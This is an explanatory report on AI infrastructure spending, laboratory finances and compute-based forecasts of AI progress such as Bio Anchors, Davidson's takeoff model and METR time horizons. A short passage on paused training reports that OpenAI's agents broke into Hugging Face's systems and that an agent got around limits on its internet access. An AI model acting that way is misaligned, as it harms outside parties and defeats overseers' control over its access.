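People who expect the spending to continue point to customer demand. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had grown 48 percent in a year, and Google's cloud revenue had more than doubled. Nicholas Mersch, an analyst quoted in Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026), argues that the boom differs from the dot-com era because customers are using the capacity companies build.

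Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence that selling AI can pay for the compute behind it. In the last quarter of 2025, the company earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned $2.08 for each dollar and made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion.

The third quarter was less encouraging. Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed to 47 percent, from more than 140 percent the quarter before. Revenue would still grow 4.7x in a year at that rate, but the company slipped back to an operating loss of $567 million, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). OpenAI lost $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion. It spent about $2.10 for every dollar it earned, down from the $2.60 implied by the 2025 accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized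 Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue then stayed flat for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections.

A rough calculation shows how much revenue the buildings and chips need. Google says that about 65 percent of its infrastructure spending goes on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last 7 to 40. If the same split holds for all four companies and the data centres last 20 years on average, the $730 billion they expect to spend in 2026 will wear out at this rate:

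$730 billion × (0.65 ÷ 6 + 0.35 ÷ 20) ≈ $92 billion a year

At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI and Anthropic together bring in $108 billion a year. Replacing one year's worth of capex would take nearly all of that, before paying for electricity or staff. AI revenue therefore has to keep growing fast for several years, though this doesn't prove that the investment will lose money, because the cloud companies have many other customers.

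The financing has also become more fragile. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. CoreWeave, which rents out chips, is in a much weaker position, and by late November investors were demanding a yield of almost 18 percent on its bonds. JM Financial compares the situation with the telecom bust of 1999 to 2001, partly because suppliers are financing their own customers. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of OpenAI's data-centre leases.

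Share prices fell sharply in the same weeks. CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) reports that an index of American chip companies had dropped more than 43 percent from its June record, and that Anthropic was trading 11 percent below the price at which it had sold shares a week earlier. Falling share prices don't directly reduce anyone's compute, and the biggest companies haven't changed their plans. "There's no pullback in any of this," the strategist Sonu Varghese says in Mint's *AI stocks look cheap, but skeptics say it's a mirage* (2026). OpenAI and the smaller cloud companies are in more danger because they need outside money. Frontier laboratories account for a large part of long-term compute contracts, so if customers moved to cheaper models and the laboratories cut back, the cloud companies would lose much of the demand they are building for.

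Capex will probably still rise in 2027, because companies have already signed contracts and started construction. Later years are much harder to predict. Oracle expects its capex to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). Neither the optimists' nor the sceptics' forecasts imply that compute will grow 4x a year. The 70 percent rise in capex that optimists expect would increase compute about 2.5x a year. If capex falls by a third, as the sceptics expect, better chips would roughly offset the cut, and companies would add about as much compute as the year before.

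### Training that laboratories put off

A laboratory can also choose not to train with the chips it has. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The next month, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned run until August 28, as it describes in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after an agent got around the limits on its internet access.

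A two-week pause cuts a year's training by about 4 percent. OpenAI can use the chips for experiments or to serve users in the meantime, although its September pause also covered tests and tool use by its best models. Installed compute therefore overstates how much compute laboratories use for training during such periods, but outsiders can't measure by how much.

A longer slowdown would matter more. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the whole industry to slow down, arguing that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. AI and chip shares fell around the world, though chip shares recovered within about a week. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz concludes from the company's prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. After the share sale, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary"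 to be confident that its systems are safe (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

A long pause would be expensive for Anthropic, because its contracts commit it to about $440 billion of payments even if the chips sit idle. New chips would also keep arriving during the pause. A laboratory whose compute grew 4x a year could stop training large models for one year and resume with four times as much compute.

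## How well does compute forecast what future AI systems can do?

Compute predicts the general pace of AI progress well, but not when AI will reach a particular ability. The most influential compute-based forecast, published in 2020, was nearly right about how fast companies would buy more compute, but it badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. Mainly for that reason, most forecasters now think its central date for AI that transforms the world, around 2050, is too late.

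In most forecasts of this kind, the forecaster estimates how much compute it would take to train a system with some level of ability, projects how much compute developers will have each year, and finds the year when they will have enough.

### The brain as a yardstick

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wrote the forecast that most people call Bio Anchors. She used biology to estimate how much compute it would take, with the methods of the time, to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

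Cotra started with the computing speed of the human brain, which she put at about 1e15 FLOP/s, although estimates differ by orders of magnitude. A 30-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so at that speed their brain has done about 1e24 FLOP. Cotra raised this "lifetime anchor" by several orders of magnitude because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than children. She was right to raise it, since training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the unadjusted figure, and Grok 4 hasn't caused a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

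Other anchors assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain and use scaling laws to estimate how many examples it would have to learn from:

Training compute = FLOP per second of thought × seconds of thought per example × number of examples

The middle term is the least certain. A model that gets feedback after every second of thought needs one second per example, while a model that learns only from the outcome of year-long projects needs a year. Cotra's central estimate was about 22 trillion examples. With a brain of 1e15 FLOP/s, that gives:

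| Feedback arrives after | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 2e28 |
| 1 hour | 8e31 |
| 1 year | 7e35 |

This is simplified, since Cotra used wide ranges and made further adjustments. Her most demanding anchor was evolution, meaning all the computation in the brains of every animal that lived before humans appeared. Nearly all of it comes from tiny worms called nematodes. According to Epoch AI, she spread 90 percent of her probability over the anchors and kept 10 percent for the chance that all of them were far too low.

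To turn a requirement into a date, she projected three things that multiply together:

Effective compute available = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The forecast date is the first year in which a developer could afford the required compute. Epoch AI's comparison of forecasting models lists a median of 2052 for Bio Anchors, with a 10 percent chance by 2031.

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast for transformative AI to 2040. She had come to think that AI could transform the world without first automating all of science. Automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon do the rest. This is an easier target, and a model can learn much of AI research from short tasks with quick feedback.

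### Bounding or pinpointing?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the method was flawed whatever numbers went into it. He didn't trust the biological anchors, and he expected researchers to find a new approach to AI that no adjustment for algorithmic efficiency could represent. The change would be like the one between 1900, when nobody could build an aeroplane, and 1920, when people could. He also argued that the 2050s were too late an estimate, because if existing methods would take that long, people would work hard to find better ones and would probably succeed sooner.

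In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, defends using the forecast more modestly, to limit the range of plausible dates. He agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for this purpose. He argues that if developers will be able to afford the compute estimated by even some of the most extreme anchors this century, transformative AI this century is likely, whichever anchor is closest to the truth.

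This defence still holds, but it leaves a much less useful forecast. A government can't use a bound of "this century" to decide whether to prepare for 2030 or 2060, and most people who cited Bio Anchors cited its median.

Yudkowsky has so far been right that Cotra's date looks too late, though perhaps not for the reason he expected. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that existing methods improved faster than Cotra assumed. Reasoning models are the nearest thing to a new approach, but Alexander thinks they were too small a change to count. They did, however, change how compute turns into ability, which could not have been forecast from training compute alone.

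### One wrong number

Alexander relies on a report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions behind the early forecasts with Epoch AI's later data. Cotra came close on spending and the price of compute, but she assumed algorithms would become about 1.3x as efficient each year, while Crox uses 3x.

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was the study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown, which implied a gain of 1.7x a year. She lowered that estimate because researchers could work directly on improving a narrow, well-defined test score but couldn't do the same for transformative AI. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

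According to Alexander, the early forecasts expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, when it really grew about 10.7x. He describes the distance to transformative AI as about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant rate, a few lines of arithmetic show how much the error matters:

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to grow a trillionfold from 2020 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
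| Early forecasts | 3.6x | 21.6 years | 2041 |
| Same, with algorithms corrected to 3x | 8.3x | 13.1 years | 2033 |
| Epoch AI's data | 10.7x | 11.7 years | 2031 |

Correcting only the estimate for algorithms removes most of the gap. Cotra's own median was later than 2041 because her model assumes that growth slows once spending becomes a noticeable share of the economy.

The blogger Nostalgebraist warned that the model's result depended on one or two rough guesses, however elaborate the rest of the model was. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values rather than ranges for quantities such as algorithmic progress. The model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

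Forecasters who didn't use compute made the same kind of error. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked, tracks how their forecasts changed. The median date on the forecasting site Metaculus for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most valuable work as well as people, went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The median in a large survey of AI researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. In 2020, Bio Anchors was about twenty years closer to today's expectations than Metaculus was. Its final date can't be scored until transformative AI arrives or the date passes without it.

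### The Direct Approach

Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach uses scaling laws, rather than comparisons with the brain, to estimate how much compute a model would need to write long, expert texts that a reader couldn't tell from a person's. The idea is that a model that can do this for scientific papers can also do much of the thinking that goes into them.

Scaling laws can answer this because the reducible loss has a second meaning. It equals the evidence that each token of human text gives a perfect judge that a person wrote it and not the model. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90 percent sure needs odds of nine to one, which takes ln 9, or about 2.2 units of evidence:

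Tokens the judge needs ≈ 2.2 ÷ reducible loss

With the corrected constants for Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.157, so a perfect judge would need about 14 tokens to tell its text from human text. For a model trained with a thousand times as much compute, the judge would need about 48 tokens.

Human judges are far from perfect, so Epoch allows for how much more text they need. Suppose a model has to pass as human for 10,000 tokens, the length of a substantial paper. Continuing the same scaling law gives:

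| Text a human judge needs, compared with a perfect one | Training compute required (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1e34 |
| 100 times as much | 4e28 |

The largest training runs could reach the lower figure by 2030, but the higher one is far beyond their range. There is little evidence about the judge's skill, and a tenfold change in it changes the requirement about 400,000-fold, which is equivalent to eight years of growth in compute at 5x a year.

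Epoch presents the estimate as an upper bound, because an AI system could do useful research without imitating people this closely. The bound also depends on extending a scaling law far beyond the models used to fit it. The method therefore replaces uncertainty about the brain with uncertainty about judges and extrapolation, and it isn't clear that the estimate is more precise.

### When AI speeds up its own development

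Bio Anchors treats AI progress as the work of people alone. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added the help that AI would give researchers. In his summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guesses that training AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training an AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022. If AI did not speed up its own development, effective compute would grow that much in about four years at 10.7x a year, or seven years at 3.6x.

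Feedback shortens this period. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that Davidson splits research on software and hardware into many tasks. The share that AI can do, together with the compute available for experiments and for running AI researchers, determines how much research gets done. A simple case shows the effect. If AI does its share of the tasks in no time and people divide the rest among themselves, research speeds up by:

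1 ÷ (1 − share automated)

If AI automates 20 percent of research tasks, research goes 1.25 times as fast. At 50 percent it goes twice as fast, and at 90 percent ten times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes when most tasks are already automated, which leaves forecasters little time to notice it. In practice, a shortage of compute for experiments would limit the speed-up.

Adding this feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put newer numbers into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of around 2030. Faster growth in compute and algorithms would by itself have moved the date only to about 2034. The rest of the change came from a judgement that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks.

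Davidson's original numbers don't fit that judgement. His central values put full automation at 1e36 FLOP with 2022 methods, automation of 20 percent of tasks at 1e32, and 1 percent at 1e30. If algorithms had improved 3x a year since 2022, Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP would be equivalent to about 1.4e28 FLOP with 2022 methods. By the original model, Grok 4 had less than a seventieth of the compute needed to do even 1 percent of tasks. Anyone who thinks 2025 models could do more than that has to lower the compute requirement, which brings the forecast date closer.

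Sarma and colleagues credit these models with explicit assumptions that others can debate. But Davidson's result depends largely on assumptions about how quickly AI takes over research tasks, and no independent group has systematically tried to replicate his model or Cotra's.

### From compute to the length of tasks

Newer forecasts can use a direct measure of what AI agents do, METR's time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly.

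They begin by assuming that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ ÷ A^β

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. If E grows steadily, A eventually does too. The right-hand side can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ, which means that:

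growth rate of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of E

Whitfill and colleagues calculate that at present growth rates, A gets halfway to this steady state within months.

The next step links growth in compute to growth in the time horizon. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1 percent:

growth rate of Y = γ × (growth rate of C + growth rate of A)

If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a laboratory's research compute, both grow at the same rate, g. Substituting the growth rate of A then gives the main result:

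growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × g

Whitfill and colleagues observe that the time horizon and research compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If both rates were constant, γ must have been constant too, which makes F a power law. As long as F remains a power law, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

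Their estimates are 0.454 for γ and, from earlier work on OpenAI, about 0.95 for λ ÷ β:

0.454 × (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.89

The horizon should therefore grow almost as fast as compute on a logarithmic scale. This is consistent with OpenAI's history from 2018 to 2025, when its research compute and its models' horizons rose at nearly the same rate.

Much of the conclusion follows from the assumption that compute for experiments is the only thing limiting better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues also try a version in which human researchers matter. In that version, if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. But neither version includes the possibility Davidson models, that AI systems doing research could speed up progress without more hardware.

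### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models trained with the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they measured horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

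Whitfill and colleagues gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting height but the same slope. That slope explained 91 percent of the remaining variation among 30 data points (R-squared 0.906). The largest models fell a little below the line. One likely reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest had less data per parameter than would have been best. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, according to Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which raised the R-squared to 0.949.

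A slope of 0.454 means that ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. Compute growth of 5x a year would by itself double horizons only about once a year, so better algorithms must have supplied the rest of the growth in horizons. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved by 3.5x a year, with a 95 percent interval from about 1.9x to 37x.

The high R-squared is weaker evidence than it looks. Larger models in a family nearly always score higher, so almost any rising line would explain much of the variation. The test covers only two families of open models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. A curve that flattens as compute grows fits slightly better, with an R-squared of 0.972.

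### A seven-year delay

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's future compute from the company's own spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that compute per dollar would keep improving at its past rate, and that after 2030 compute would grow as fast as in the last projected year. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's compute follows the past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

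With the slowdown, AI would first complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone would come seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows. For example, if the growth rate of horizons halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 would slip by one year, and one due at the start of 2035 would slip by seven.

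The delays get longer if returns to compute diminish. With the flattening curve, AI's ability to do week-long tasks with 50 percent reliability is delayed by seven years, compared with two in the main forecast. If returns increase instead, the delays are shorter than in the main forecast.

Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative. OpenAI's plans had already changed by 2026, when it expected to triple its compute spending in a year. If the relationship between growth rates still holds, it is more useful than the scenario's dates.

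### Horizons sped up, but compute did not

The argument needs both trends to be constant, but newer data show that the growth of time horizons has accelerated. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, May 2026) finds a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's horizons at 80 percent reliability. Doubling every seven months means growth of 3.3x a year, while doubling every four months means 8x and every 89 days about 17x.

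| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

If time horizons had kept doubling every seven months after GPT-5, they would have reached about 6.5 hours in February 2026, roughly half of what METR measured. A correction METR made in March 2026 lowers recent values by up to 20 percent, too little to explain the difference. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the trend since the spring of 2026 is unknown.

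Compute shows no sign of a matching acceleration. GPT-5 probably took less than 2.1e26 FLOP to train, at most about ten times as much as GPT-4. With a slope of 0.454, a tenfold increase would make the time horizon about three times as long, but GPT-5's is about 60 times as long as GPT-4's. OpenAI's total research compute grew roughly threefold in 2025, close to its long-run rate.

If horizons double every four months and training compute grows 4x to 5x a year, Whitfill and colleagues' equation implies that algorithms would have to improve by more than 20x a year, instead of 3.5x, to explain the acceleration. That rate would include every cause of progress except training compute.

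Run-time compute is probably one of the main causes of the acceleration, which began the year OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model. Extra steps help most on long tasks. AISI's security tests showed how much horizons can lengthen with larger token budgets, but the equation leaves out the compute a model uses after training.

Reinforcement learning also fits the timing, since laboratories could at first expand it many times over while adding little to their total compute use. Much of it used programming tasks, and METR's tasks are also mostly programming, so horizons in law or management may have grown more slowly. But Ho and colleagues found some evidence that progress on a wide range of benchmarks also sped up in 2024, so the change may not be limited to programming.

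If most of the gain came from expanding reinforcement learning and run-time compute from almost nothing, growth should slow once both use a large share of the budget. If AI systems have started to speed up research, as in Davidson's model, growth could continue to accelerate. Alexander thinks this speedup in research had barely begun by early 2026.

The returns to effective compute could also be increasing. An agent that learns to notice and fix its mistakes may find a two-week task only slightly harder than a one-week task, in which case F isn't a power law. Some of the mismatch may also come from the lack of compute estimates for 2026 models.

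The acceleration shortens the predicted delay for the nearer milestones. A working month is about 167 hours, a little over three doublings from the 16 hours reached in March 2026. At four months per doubling, AI would reach month-long tasks at 50 percent reliability around May 2027. Even at seven months per doubling, it would reach them in early 2028, about when the projected slowdown in OpenAI's compute begins. A slowdown would still matter for longer tasks and higher reliability.

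### Measuring AI instead of the brain

Some forecasters have responded by using measurements of existing systems to estimate how much compute a capability requires. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will be so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Its model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this would take. In 2026 the group also began using AI companies' revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

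These measures are more practical than comparisons with the brain because forecasters can check them every few months and correct their models. More research on brains would not have shown Cotra that algorithms were improving 3x a year. The measures also include gains from reinforcement learning, run-time compute and better software, which a count of training FLOP misses. Revenue adds evidence that customers find the systems useful outside a test.

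Time horizons, programmers' productivity and revenue each have weaknesses as measures of AI capabilities. Time horizons come mostly from software tasks, and METR's tasks are now too short to test the best models. Programmers can write code faster without finishing projects faster if testing or decisions hold them up. Revenue depends on prices, competition and how quickly companies adopt new tools, so it can rise or stall for reasons that have little to do with the models' abilities.

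Such a forecast still depends on compute. The new measures help estimate how far away the target is, and growth in effective compute determines how fast developers approach it. Slower compute growth would therefore push back the dates in these forecasts too.

### Trends, particular abilities and economic effects

Compute predicts averages best. Training compute has grown fairly steadily for more than a decade. Loss tracks it closely, and average scores across many tests track it more loosely. Genewein and colleagues expect effective compute to grow about another 1,000-fold by the end of the decade if present trends hold.

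Growth in compute is predictable only over long periods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 90 percent interval of 1.5x to 11.8x for annual growth in frontier training compute from 2022 to 2024. If continued for five years, the low rate would multiply compute by about 8 and the high rate by about 230,000.

Dates are harder to forecast because the compute requirement is so uncertain. In the simplified version of Bio Anchors, moving from feedback every second to feedback every year multiplies the requirement by about 30 million. This delays the forecast date by a little over seven years if effective compute grows 10.7x a year, and by more than thirteen years if it grows 3.6x. When growth is fast, errors in the requirement change the date less, which is one reason newer forecasts are closer together. An unexpected slowdown would spread them out again.

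Compute is a very poor predictor of particular abilities. In a 2025 survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 percent or less. By 2026 OpenAI was claiming an AI-produced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. The experts could all see the same compute trends in 2025, but they couldn't tell from them whether to expect such a result in one year or fifteen.

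Economic effects are the hardest to predict from compute because they also depend on what people do with the technology. American factories became much more productive only two to four decades after adopting electricity, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. In the survey of researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of work. A more accurate forecast of compute would do little to narrow this 69-year gap between answers to similar-sounding questions.
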